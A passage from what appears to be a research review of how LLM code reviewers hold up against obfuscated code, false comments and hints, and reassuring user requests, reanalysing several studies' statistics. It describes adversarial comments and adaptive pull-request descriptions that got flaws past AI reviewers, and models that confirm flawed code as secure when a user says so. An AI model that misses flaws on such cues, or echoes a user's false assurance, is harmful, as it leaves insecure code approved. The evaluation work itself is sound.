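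The same problem affects the finding about reasoning. Li and colleagues report that reasoning models generally did better on plain code, but that in the Qwen and Llama families they were more likely to get worse after obfuscation. The fifteen models include six pairs of a standard model and one trained for reasoning. The table gives each pair's success rates on plain code, with the standard model first.

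| Pair | Solidity | C++ | Python | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B / R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48% / 29% | 13% / 14% | 11% / 13% | 8% / 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B / R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62% / 52% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 13% | 8% / 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% / 58% | 12% / 19% | 16% / 14% | 8% / 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B / R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46% / 46% | 24% / 15% | 17% / 17% | 13% / 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B / R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55% / 59% | 26% / 19% | 23% / 17% | 16% / 10% |
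| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 83% / 78% | 29% / 24% | 24% / 20% | 17% / 29% |

The reasoning model leads in 8 of the 24 comparisons, ties in 3 and trails in 13. Averaged over all 24, the standard models found 26.5% of the flaws and the reasoning models 25.8%. The other three models, all from OpenAI, have no counterparts, but including them in the averages puts the reasoning models ahead by less than one point. These figures show almost none of the claimed advantage for reasoning models on plain code.

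The second half of the finding is harder to check, because Li and colleagues show the rates of worsening for individual models only in charts, but the success rates after obfuscation allow a few comparisons. On C, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 29% in plain code to an average of 24% over the twelve edits, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed at 17%. On Solidity, DeepSeek-V3's fell more, from 83% to 80%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 78% to 77%. The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models both started at 8% on C and averaged between 5% and 6% after the edits.

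Some of these falls are large because the model started with a higher success rate. When GPT-4o virtualized the C files, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell by 24 points, from 29% to 5%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell by 16 points, from 17% to 1%. But DeepSeek-V3 lost about 94% of its original success rate and DeepSeek-R1 lost about 83%, so DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, looks more fragile only when the fall is measured in points.

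This objection doesn't explain away the result for Qwen and Llama. In those two families, the reasoning models started no higher on average than their partners (23% against 24%), so they had no extra successes to lose. If the charts show that they got worse more often, they must have lost a larger share of what they had found. A plausible reason is that a model that works through code step by step may do worse when the steps become harder to follow. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found that reasoning-tuned models have trouble with obfuscated code in much the same patterns as human programmers.

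Run-to-run variation could also explain the result. If the Qwen and Llama reasoning models vary more between identical runs, they would get worse more often even if obfuscation had no effect on them. They would also improve more often, but the paper's summary describes improvements as less consistent without giving rates by model.

The pairs don't isolate the effect of writing a reasoning trace either. The two models in each pair were trained differently, and the standard models may have done some reasoning in their audit reports before naming a flaw.

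## Misleading cues in questions about what code does

The edits in the obfuscation study by Li and colleagues made no false claims about the code. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) added such claims to working programs as comments, printed messages and hints about the answer. They also had the same models answer with and without step-by-step reasoning.

### Predicting what a function returns

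The models in this experiment weren't reviewing code. Each question contained a short Python function and a call to it, and the model had to predict the value that the call returns. A reviewer needs the same skill. To find the flaw in `store`, for example, it has to work out what the code does when `n` is −1. But a reviewer must first think of trying −1 and must then recognise that the result is dangerous. Here the question supplies the input, and running the program settles the answer, so a wrong prediction points to a failure to follow the code. (How far such results carry over to review is a separate question.)

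The 1,279 questions came from two existing collections, CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. The 800 from CRUXEval are about short functions that a language model wrote, all with the uninformative name `f`. The 479 from LiveCodeBench are about 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Seventeen models answered the questions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so current reviewers run on newer ones.

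One of the LiveCodeBench questions asks what a function equivalent to this one returns for the string `0011`:

```python
def minimumCost(s):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, len(s)):
        before, current = s[k - 1], s[k]
        if before != current:
            total += min(k, len(s) - k)
    return total  # The return value is 3
```

The loop compares each character with the one before it. In `0011`, the two differ only at position 2, where the function adds the smaller of 2 and 4 − 2. So it returns 2, and the comment on the last line is false.

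That comment is one of seven alterations. The table shows how each one changed this function and how many percentage points of accuracy the seventeen models lost on average when they answered directly.

| Alteration | In `minimumCost` | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names | The function becomes `f` and `s` becomes `Var_1` | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Roundabout conditions | The test goes into a one-item sequence and comes straight out again | 1.5 | 1.9 |
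| Garbage code | A loop that never runs, and functions that nothing calls | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of the above | | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Contradictory comments | A comment claims that the result is always zero | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Contradictory print statements | The program prints similar claims | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hint | A comment gives the return value as 3 | 7.1 | 17.8 |

GPT-4o wrote the contradictory comments, and the researchers chose ones that were plainly false but generic enough to fit almost any program. It also wrote separate hints for each question by changing the right answer into a plausible wrong one. After every alteration, the researchers ran the program to confirm that it still worked correctly, which is a stronger check than Li and colleagues' manual reading. The print statements change the screen output but do not change the returned value.

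Renaming lowered scores only a little on CRUXEval, whose functions had no helpful names. On LiveCodeBench, it lowered the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 by more than 16 points each. Most of what Lam and colleagues describe as a compounding effect of combining the three structural edits is simple addition. The separate losses add up to 11.8 points on CRUXEval and 14.0 on LiveCodeBench, and the combined losses are only slightly larger.

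Later papers often cite an average accuracy drop of 23.2%, a figure from the published abstract. This drop is relative to the original accuracy and averaged over the combined structural edits and the three kinds of false text. The average loss is about 13 percentage points.

Random variation explains little of this. The researchers asked for three direct answers to every question, and in 95.8% of cases all three were right or all three were wrong. They report only net changes in accuracy, not how many individual answers flipped.

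### The same models with and without written steps

The prompt for direct answers instructed the model to give only its prediction, while the step-by-step prompt instructed it to execute the program one step at a time first. The next table gives average accuracy over the seventeen models and both collections, and the share of original accuracy lost.

| Version of the code | Direct | Step by step | Share lost, direct | Share lost, step by step |
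|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 77.6% | | |
| Combined structural edits | 43.4% | 66.9% | 25% | 15% |
| Contradictory comments | 44.0% | 66.5% | 24% | 15% |
| Contradictory print statements | 44.2% | 63.0% | 24% | 20% |
| False hints | 46.3% | 73.0% | 20% | 6% |

Asking for written steps is better for someone who only wants the right answer. All seventeen models were more accurate with written steps on each of the four kinds of altered code. On average, the models were more accurate on altered code with written steps than on the original code without them.

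It is harder to say whether the steps made the models more *robust*, and the researchers' account changed. An early version of the paper states that step-by-step prompting "significantly improves LLM robustness", but in slides for the published version, Lam and colleagues write "Robustness gains remain limited". The average loss with written steps barely changed, from 13.7% in the early version to 13.8% in the published one.

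Each statement matches a different way of measuring the loss. As a share of original accuracy, the average loss fell from 23.2% to 13.7%, which is a large improvement. In percentage points, it fell only from 13.1 to 10.1, and five of the seventeen models lost more points with written steps than without. A higher starting score explains part of the difference, as it did for the reasoning models that Li and colleagues tested.

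A third measure copes better with unequal starting points. If a model is right with probability $p$, its odds of being right are

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the models answered directly, the alterations lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 44.3% and the odds of a correct answer from 1.35 to 0.80. When the models wrote out their steps, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 67.4% and the odds from 3.46 to 2.07. The odds fell by about 40% in both cases. This rough calculation from averages suggests that writing out the steps made the models better at the task but not much less sensitive to the alterations overall.

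The exception is false hints, which cut the odds by 36% when models answered directly and 22% when they wrote out their steps. A hint names a specific answer, which a model that works through the program can compare with its own. Print statements cut the odds more with written steps (51%) than with direct answers (41%).

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The direct prompt contained two worked examples while the step-by-step prompt contained one, and the researchers collected only one step-by-step answer per question. Neither difference is likely to produce a 20-point gap in accuracy, but both make small differences between rows less certain.

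### How false statements get past the written steps

Print statements may do more damage to written steps because a model that executes the code line by line can skip a comment but not a print statement. The false message therefore often ends up in the trace. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to predict the result of a function that counts characters. It copied out a printed message saying that the function outputs an empty list. It then counted every character correctly, but still answered with an empty list and cited the message as its reason.

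Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake without citing a reason. It was asked about a function that finds the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers alternately rise and fall by one. The correct answer was 4, but a hint in the code gave it as 3. The model reached 4 in its trace, as it had without the hint, then gave 3 as the final value. In another example, GPT-4o traced a function correctly but then claimed that one of its operations had no effect, matching a false comment in the code that the model never mentioned in its trace.

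These examples resemble the records in which Hu and colleagues found sound reasoning followed by a contradictory verdict. The examples here are stronger evidence about the cause, because the wrong answer matches the false text in the input. Still, the researchers selected them as illustrations, so they don't show how often a correct trace ends in a wrong answer.

Lam and colleagues also tried telling three models to ignore comments. This had almost no effect when the models answered directly. On LiveCodeBench questions with contradictory comments, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 39.7% to 41.8%, and the scores of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B barely changed. When the models wrote out their steps, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still ten points below its score on the original code. The other two gained less than two points, though the comments had lowered their scores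 less.

### Working backwards from a result

The researchers also reversed the task on the CRUXEval functions, giving the model a return value and asking for an input that produces it. This is closer to code review in one respect, because a reviewer looks for an input that leads to a bad result.

Structural edits and false hints again reduced accuracy. Relative to the original accuracy, the structural edits caused a drop of 27% with direct answers and 20% with written steps, and the hints caused drops of 20% and 12%. Contradictory comments did not reduce accuracy on average, and they raised it slightly with direct answers.

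A question of this kind can have many right answers, and a false comment sometimes pointed towards an easy one. In one example, GPT-4o had to find an input for a function that applies a series of rules to a piece of text. It got the original version wrong because it applied two rules in the wrong order. Comments in the altered version claimed that most of the operations didn't affect the result, so the model looked for an input that wouldn't trigger any of them and found a correct one. Lam and colleagues regard this as a shortcut that avoids understanding the program, and don't count such gains as robustness.

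Writing out steps helped the weakest model in the test, Llama 3.1 8B, on the original functions, raising the rate at which it found a valid input from 37.1% to 41.6%. After the structural edits, writing out steps lowered that rate from 25.8% to 15.9%. A weak model may make so many mistakes tracing cluttered code that it does better with a quick guess.

### Models trained to reason

The researchers separately tested three more models, all trained to write long traces: OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. These models answered at least 93% of the original questions correctly. No model's accuracy fell by as much as two points on either collection with the combined structural edits, or by more than four with contradictory print statements.

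False hints separated them. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench, with the average length of the reasoning trace in tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, false hint | Trace length, original | Trace length, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 71.6% | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 | 2,597 |
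| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 | 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B kept nearly all their accuracy but wrote well over twice as much. At high effort, o3-mini wrote more than three times as much and still got over a quarter of the questions wrong. It did better at low effort, which doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning makes a model harder to mislead. But the extra effort did help against contradictory comments, where o3-mini lost 5.6 points on LiveCodeBench at high effort and 12.3 at low.

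Some of the wrong answers at high effort may be unfinished, because the researchers cut o3-mini off at 20,000 tokens and its longest traces reached that limit. If the other traces were as short as those for the original code, about 14% of responses would have to hit the limit to bring the average to 3,767 tokens. Unfinished answers could then explain at most half of the 28-point fall.

### Reasoning collapse

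In four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions with false hints, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens, which Lam and colleagues call reasoning collapse. In one case they describe, a function looks for three numbers in a list where the middle one is larger than the other two. It returns the smallest sum of any such three, or −1 if there are none. The list 6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5 falls and then rises, so the correct answer was −1, but the hint gave 12.

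QwQ-32B worked through the loops and got −1. It repeated part of the calculation as a check and got −1 again, still without mentioning the hint. It then brought up the comment about 12 and recalculated over and over, with the same result each time. Next it searched for numbers that add up to 12, found 3, 4 and 5 in the list, and argued that the answer ought to be 12. Eventually it wrote that it was confused, then repeated "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until the run was cut off.

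The researchers explain this as a form of cognitive dissonance, the psychological term for the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. They suggest that the model tries to justify the hint but can't abandon its own calculation. As evidence, they report that the running total of words such as "hmm" and "wait" followed a quadratic curve almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9991$), so these words appeared at a steadily increasing rate. The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a running total can only go up and smooth curves tend to fit running totals well.

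The ending, at least, has a less psychological explanation. Language models sometimes get stuck in loops because each repetition of a word makes the next one more probable. The hint may have started the repeated checking, which may then have turned into an ordinary loop. The hint does seem to have been necessary, because the longest trace in QwQ-32B's 5,916 runs on the other versions and on CRUXEval had fewer than 19,000 tokens.

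In the case described, the collapse left the question unanswered, even though the model had found the right answer near the start. If all four collapsed runs ended that way, they could account for most of QwQ-32B's lost accuracy, since it answered only five fewer questions correctly with the hints. A code reviewer that collapsed would also return no verdict. If a product treats a missing verdict as no problems found, the failure could look like a clean review unless the service reported it.

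A collapsed run is also more than 20 times as long as QwQ-32B's average trace for the original questions. But the four collapses made up only about 12% of the extra tokens that the hints caused on LiveCodeBench. The rest came from runs in which the model checked for longer and then stopped, nearly always with the right answer.

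## False comments and reassuring instructions

The false comments in *CodeCrash* made models worse at predicting what a function returns, but that doesn't show whether a false comment can hide a flaw from a security reviewer. Two studies from early 2026 tested false reassurance in security review, with opposite main results. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, added false comments to flawed programs and found no significant loss of detection in any of eight models. Mitropoulos and colleagues told four models that flawed code was secure, and the share that one model flagged fell from 97% to 4%.

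Attackers already write text for such systems to read. In *Adversarial deception* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare reports that in March 2026 it found scripts on its platform with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems. The two studies here tested a milder tactic, which is to claim falsely that the code is safe without telling the model what to do.

### False comments on short programs

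Thornton wrote 100 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known flaw that conventional analysis tools can also detect. He then made several versions of each program with identical executable code and different comments. The bare version has no comments. In the main attack version, the comments claim, for example, that a security team has approved the line or that another system already filters the input. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), which studies models that grade code for correctness, lists comments claiming expertise or correctness among the possible sources of bias.

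The table compares the bare version with the main attack version.

| Model | Programs | Found, bare | Found, false comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 100 | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 75 | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
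| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 100 | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

McNemar's test gave a p-value above 0.21 for every model, so none of the changes is statistically significant. The rows total 48 newly missed flaws and 53 newly found ones, which does not suggest a general fall in detection.

The averages hide a large difference between models. Llama's detection rate fell by one point, but 23 of its 100 verdicts flipped. Claude Opus 4.6 also fell by one point, and only one of its verdicts flipped. Across the five commercial models, about 6% of verdicts flipped, compared with 25% across the three open ones. (The paper's text puts the open models' flips at 10 to 17 each, but its own table gives 22 to 29.)

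Thornton's results can't show how many of Llama's 23 flips the comments caused, because he ran each model only once per condition, at a temperature of 0.3. He argues that leading models give nearly the same yes-or-no judgments every time at that setting. His data support this for Claude Opus 4.6, which flipped once in 100 programs and so probably varies very little between identical runs. But Llama's judgments could differ between identical runs up to about 23% of the time, in which case the comments might have had no effect. Running the programs without comments a second time would have measured this variation and required 100 more calls per model.

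A false comment may have had a real effect on one Java program with an authorization flaw. Three of the five commercial models missed the flaw only when the comment was present. The comment may have been unusually persuasive, or the flaw may be borderline for every model. Repeated runs would again have helped to clarify the result.

Thornton also gave the commercial models other kinds of comments. One set misdescribes the code more subtly, for example by calling a database query "parameterized" (a safe way to pass in user input) when it isn't. Another set describes the code accurately and warns about the flaw. All five models found fewer flaws with the misleading comments than with the accurate ones, by two to five points. The differences are small, and the five results aren't independent because the models all reviewed the same programs. Still, they suggest that a comment's content has some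 influence, which the comparison in the table doesn't show.

Even comments that accurately pointed out the flaw raised detection by at most three points over the code without comments. Claude Opus 4.6 missed five flaws without them and four with a warning in the file. Either the models gave little weight to comments in general, or some of these misses were scoring errors.

### Keywords and statistical power

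Thornton's scoring counts a flaw as found if the response contains at least one word or phrase from a list for that type of flaw. This method is consistent and takes little compute, but it can't distinguish "this line allows SQL injection" from "the comment rules out SQL injection, and the code looks fine". A model misled by a false comment could therefore be credited with finding the flaw because it repeated the comment.

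Thornton argues that any such error cancels out, because both versions of a program are scored with the same keyword list. But the bare version has no comment to repeat, so this error can occur only in the version with false comments, where it would count misses as hits. Thornton checked 74 responses by hand. Of the 14 responses to more elaborate false comments, one counted as a hit only because it repeated the comment. The audit gives no such rate for the main attack version, and it covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat, not the open models, where most of the flips occurred. An echo rate of one in 14 would be larger than any fall in the table. The true rate is probably lower, since the prompt asked for a list of vulnerabilities in a fixed format, and a model that had accepted the comment might return an empty list.

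The test also contains no sound programs, so it can't penalise a reviewer for false alarms.

Thornton defends the single runs with a calculation of statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. If false comments lowered detection by 10 points, he reasons, there would be about ten new misses and no new finds, which gives $p = 0.002$, and he infers a power above 99%. This treats the expected result as if it were certain. The number of new misses would vary around ten, and McNemar's test needs at least six to reach the 5% level when no flips go the other way. With 100 programs and a 10% chance of a new miss on each,

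$$P(b \ge 6) = 0.94 \qquad \text{where } b \sim \text{Binomial}(100,\ 0.10)$$

That is still good. For a five-point effect, which Thornton treats as the smallest that matters in practice, the same calculation gives 38%.

Both figures also assume that no verdicts flip from "safe" to "vulnerable", and for the open models many did. With 23 flips, at least 17 would have to go from "vulnerable" to "safe" for the result to be significant, a fall of 11 points. By a rough calculation, a true fall of 10 points would be significant only about half the time in a model whose verdicts flip as often as Llama's. An approximate 95% confidence interval for Llama runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 8. The data therefore support the claim that false comments rarely affect Claude Opus 4.6 on programs like these, but they are too noisy to support Thornton's further claim that the open models are just as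 robust.

The same problem affects his finding that "sophisticated attacks fail". He tried three kinds of more elaborate comment, such as detailed records of an invented security review, but only on the first 30 programs. None of these is in Java, the hardest of the three languages, and the commercial models found 98% of the flaws in these programs when they had no comments. Even if a model misses none of 30 flaws, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

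### Telling the model that the code is secure

Mitropoulos and colleagues changed the request but not the code. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on the 247 flawed and 250 repaired files described earlier, which are written in C, PHP and JavaScript. The flaws are out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a web page to run their own script.

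The request came in five versions. The neutral one asked the model to review the code for potential vulnerabilities. Two others suggested a problem, one mildly ("there might be a security issue") and the other by stating that the code had a named type of flaw. The last two were reassuring. In the mild one, the user said they believed the code was secure and asked the model to verify this. In the strong one, the user said the code had been reviewed and was free of the named type of flaw, and asked the model to confirm it. The named type was always the one the file had, or had before it was repaired.

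The table shows the share of flawed files that each model flagged.

| Model | Neutral | Mild reassurance | Strong reassurance | Fall, neutral to strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 74.1% | 3.6% | 93.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 59.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.1% | 53.8% | 42.9 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 94.3% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |

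The paper gives the range of these falls as 16 to 93, sometimes in per cent and sometimes in percentage points, but the counts show that they are percentage points. GPT-4o-mini flagged 240 of the 247 files under the neutral request and 9 under the strong reassurance, a fall of 231 files, or 93.5% of the total. As a share of the files each model flagged under the neutral request, the falls range from 17% to 96%.

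GPT-4o-mini's odds of answering "vulnerable" went from about 34 to 1 in favour to 26 to 1 against, a change too large to come from a few borderline cases. However, the model had flagged 242 of the 250 repaired files under the neutral request too, so its original "vulnerable" was close to a default answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4% of both the flawed and the repaired files. The researchers examined 160 of the false alarms and found that many rested on surface patterns, such as the mere presence of `memcpy` or the assumption that every variable holds user input.

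A model that can barely tell flawed files from repaired ones has little detection ability to lose, so the reassurance may mostly have made it less ready to raise an alarm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that Shahriar and colleagues reached this conclusion about eight models after adding cues such as a note that an automated analysis had marked the function safe. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) makes the general point that a cue's effect on security review depends on how it changes verdicts on both vulnerable and harmless samples. Mitropoulos and colleagues report results for the reassuring requests only on flawed files, so it isn't known how many false alarms the same requests would have prevented on the repaired ones.

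### How many real findings were lost

The researchers also checked by hand whether each alarm on a flawed file identified the actual flaw. Their percentages are exact enough to recover the counts:

| Model | Right flaw, neutral | Right flaw, strong reassurance | Something else, neutral | Something else, strong reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 8 | 163 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49 | 13 | 120 | 8 |
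| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 72 | 158 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 91 | 136 | 105 |

GPT-4o-mini lost about 90% of the flaws it had correctly identified, and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost about 73%. DeepSeek V3's fall of 43 points is much less serious, because 97 of the 106 alarms it lost had pointed to something other than the known flaw. DeepSeek and Gemini each lost only nine correct findings, or 3.6 points. The paper marks both changes as significant at the 0.1% level, which can't be right. Even if exactly nine verdicts had changed, all in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.4%, and the type of test the paper uses gives about 40% when applied to these totals.

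The wording of the strong reassurance probably explains much of DeepSeek's fall. The model was asked to confirm that the file was free of one named type of flaw, so it could reasonably take the request as covering only that type and leave out other suspected flaws. The mild reassurance named no type, and under it DeepSeek reported something other than the known flaw in 160 files, compared with 158 under the neutral request. Gemini's count also rose slightly, from 136 to 145.

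Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been reacting to the phrasing as much as to the claim. When the user said there might be a security issue, Haiku flagged 43% of the repaired files, down from 68% under the neutral request, though a hint of danger should have raised the rate. Perhaps Haiku was less likely to flag files when the user offered an opinion and asked it to check. If so, some of the drop under the mild reassurance was not caused by the reassurance itself.

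The paper also claims that reassurance affects models far more than warnings do, by a factor of 4 to 114. The largest figure compares GPT-4o-mini's 93.5-point fall on flawed files with a rise of 0.8 points in false alarms on repaired ones. But that model had already flagged all but eight of the repaired files, so warnings could hardly have raised the rate. Correct findings give a fairer comparison. A strong warning led GPT-4o-mini to identify 29 flaws it hadn't identified before, compared with a net loss of 69 under strong reassurance. For DeepSeek V3, the warning gained 39 and the reassurance lost nine. (The warning names the type of flaw, so it gives away part of the answer.)

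The differences by flaw type are harder to interpret. Under the strong reassurance, all four models missed the flaws in 34 files. Of these, 23 had memory flaws and the other 11 had SQL injection or XSS flaws. The repairs to these files were often subtle, such as changing `>` to `>=` or adding a check for zero. But we can't say that memory flaws were more likely to go unnoticed without knowing how many of the 247 files had them. The paper also reports that the "true positive rate" for injection flaws rose under reassurance, by as much as 59.6 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku on XSS in JavaScript. That figure seems to be the share of the remaining alarms that were right. Haiku correctly identified only 13 flaws of any type under the strong reassurance, down from 49, so the rise mainly reflects how few alarms were left.

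The models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so they were in effect direct classifiers. The experiment therefore can't show whether tracing the code first would have protected them or given them more opportunities to reason their way into agreeing.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Mitropoulos and colleagues' headline figure counts every "yes", while Thornton scores answers by keywords specific to the flaw in each program. His measure is therefore closer to their hand-checked count of correct findings. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost less than four points on the hand-checked count, about as much as Sonar Pro lost in Thornton's test. The difference in scoring does not explain the collapse of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

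The most likely explanation for the difference is where the claim appears. A comment is part of the material under review and could have been written by anyone, while the request comes from the user, whose instructions models are trained to follow. Thornton points to training that teaches models to rank instructions above text in the data they receive, which would give a request more influence than a comment. The request in this case also asked for a particular answer, so a model that "confirms" the code is secure may be complying with the user rather than misjudging the code.

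An outside contributor can write comments but normally can't write the reviewer's instructions, so Study 1 is more direct evidence of how much a careless or biased user can distort a review than of what an attacker can achieve. A pull request's title and description fall between comments and instructions, because the contributor writes them but the reviewer may read them as describing its task.

Neither study isolates the effect of where the reassurance appears. Doing that would require testing the same reassuring sentence in a comment and in the request, on the same flawed and repaired files, with several runs of each.

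File length may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Thornton's programs are at most a few dozen lines long, and the flaw is often one recognisable line, such as a query built by joining strings. The other study's files typically run to hundreds of lines, and under the neutral request the models correctly identified only 20% to 40% of the flaws. A model that hasn't found a specific flaw has little evidence to weigh against the user's assurance. In all four models, correct findings survived strong reassurance better than the other alarms did, which fits this explanation. But for DeepSeek and Gemini, naming the flaw type could produce the same pattern. Length also can't explain the whole difference, since all four models read the same long files and Gemini lost far less than GPT-4o-mini.

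Difficulty may also help explain why Thornton's result differs from *CodeCrash*, where false comments did lower accuracy. Thornton suggests that security review relies on recognising known patterns, which a comment can't easily disguise. Predicting a return value requires the model to work through the program, so a false comment could mislead it at more steps.

**Model generation.** Mitropoulos and colleagues chose models because they were cheap enough to run on large amounts of code, while most of Thornton's commercial models were their makers' leading products in early 2026. Newer and larger models seem harder to sway. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), which tests review agents on pull requests that remove security checks, found that attributing the change to an AI agent had little effect on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 but worked well on Grok Code Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano is recent but small,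 so release date alone is a poor guide to how easily a model is swayed. The agents often noticed the missing check, repeated the contributor's claim that something else provided the same protection, and approved the change without looking for that other protection.

Thornton's results for open models are evidence against this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 are about as old as the models in the other study, and false comments didn't noticeably lower their detection rates either. The results are noisy, but a fall of 60 or 90 points would have been obvious. Age and size may make a model more likely to follow a leading request without making it much more likely to be misled by comments.

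**Fixed or adaptive tests.** Thornton wrote his comments once, without seeing how any model responded, and he excludes attackers who revise their comments. This limits how far his result extends, but it can't explain why the two studies' headline results differ, because the reassuring requests in the other study were also fixed. The revised version of that study's paper, *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), also reports a second study, in which fixed pull-request descriptions were ineffective against two commercial review tools and sometimes aroused suspicion. Descriptions revised in response to a local copy of the reviewer got 32 of 33 reintroduced flaws through. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports success rates above 90% against four vulnerability detectors in an adaptive test that used only comments.

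Some of that success may come from repeated attempts, since an unstable reviewer will eventually miss a flaw by chance. Chance would contribute little with a reviewer as steady as Claude Opus 4.6 was in Thornton's test. But his result for that model covers only 100 comments, none of them tailored to it.

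## Whether reasoning makes a reviewer more or less robust

No published experiment seems to have compared how often the same edits change one security reviewer's verdict with its reasoning switched on and with it switched off. Six studies cover parts of the question.

| Study | Task | What changed | Which models reasoned | Held constant | Result for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Find a flaw and its cause | Many edits stacked in each program | Four of ten | Programs, prompts | Lost more points but a smaller share |
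| Li and colleagues | Name the type of flaw | One kind of edit per copy | One in each of six pairs | Files, edits, model family | Reportedly worse for Qwen and Llama, mixed for DeepSeek |
| Lam and colleagues | Predict a return value | Structure, or false text | All 17, in half of the test | Model, questions | Lost a smaller share, but odds fell about equally |
| Sun and colleagues | Detect a flaw | Five types of edit | GPT-5-mini | Functions, edits | Much steadier, with many false alarms |
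| Thornton | List the flaws | False comments | No comparison | Executable code | None |
| Mitropoulos and colleagues | Answer yes or no, then explain | The user's request | None before the verdict | Files | None |

Only Lam and colleagues compared each model with itself, and their models predicted return values instead of looking for flaws.

### Points, shares and odds

Lu and colleagues published F1 scores for individual models, giving credit only for detections that name the right cause. The group averages below are calculated from those scores.

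| Prompt | Group | Original | Rewritten | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Four reasoning models | 75.6 | 44.1 | 31.5 | 42% |
| Basic | Six standard models | 38.7 | 15.2 | 23.5 | 61% |
| Type of flaw named | Four reasoning models | 91.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 21% |
| Type of flaw named | Six standard models | 42.7 | 31.1 | 11.6 | 27% |

With both prompts, the reasoning models lost more points than the standard models but a smaller share of their starting score, so whether they were less or more robust depends on the measure. They still scored far higher on the rewritten programs, and their average there was higher than the standard models' average on the originals.

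Comparing the odds gives yet another result, which is close to a tie. This comparison uses recall, a proportion that can be converted to odds, because F1 isn't a probability. With the basic prompt, the reasoning models' average recall fell from 76% to 39%, and the standard models' fell from 43% to 16%. The odds of catching and correctly explaining a flaw therefore fell by about 80% for the reasoning models and 75% for the standard models.

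The four reasoning models were also split. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 lost about a fifth of their F1 scores with the basic prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 lost two thirds, more than the standard models lost on average. The reasoning group's average is therefore a poor summary of how any of the four performed.

The most closely matched pair of models in the set is DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. R1 was steadier on the rewritten programs, losing 17 points while V3 lost 40. But in the obfuscation test by Li and colleagues, only R1's score fell on the C files. The scoring may explain part of this reversal, because every file in that test was flawed, so it didn't penalise V3's frequent false alarms.

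Whether reasoning helps can also depend on how many false alarms are acceptable. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared models with thinking on and off as detectors of unsafe text and of hallucinations (claims that a source doesn't support). On hallucinations, QwQ-32B had an average accuracy of 85.8% with thinking and 81.4% without. But when false alarms were limited to 1% of sound items, the model caught 39% of the hallucinations with thinking and 52% without. The two modes were level at a 3% limit, and thinking was ahead at 15%.

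This may be because a conclusion stated in the trace makes the final label nearly certain, so strong suspicions are hard to separate from weak ones. Flaws are rare in real repositories, so a team scanning one would care most about the strict limits.

### What else differs besides the reasoning

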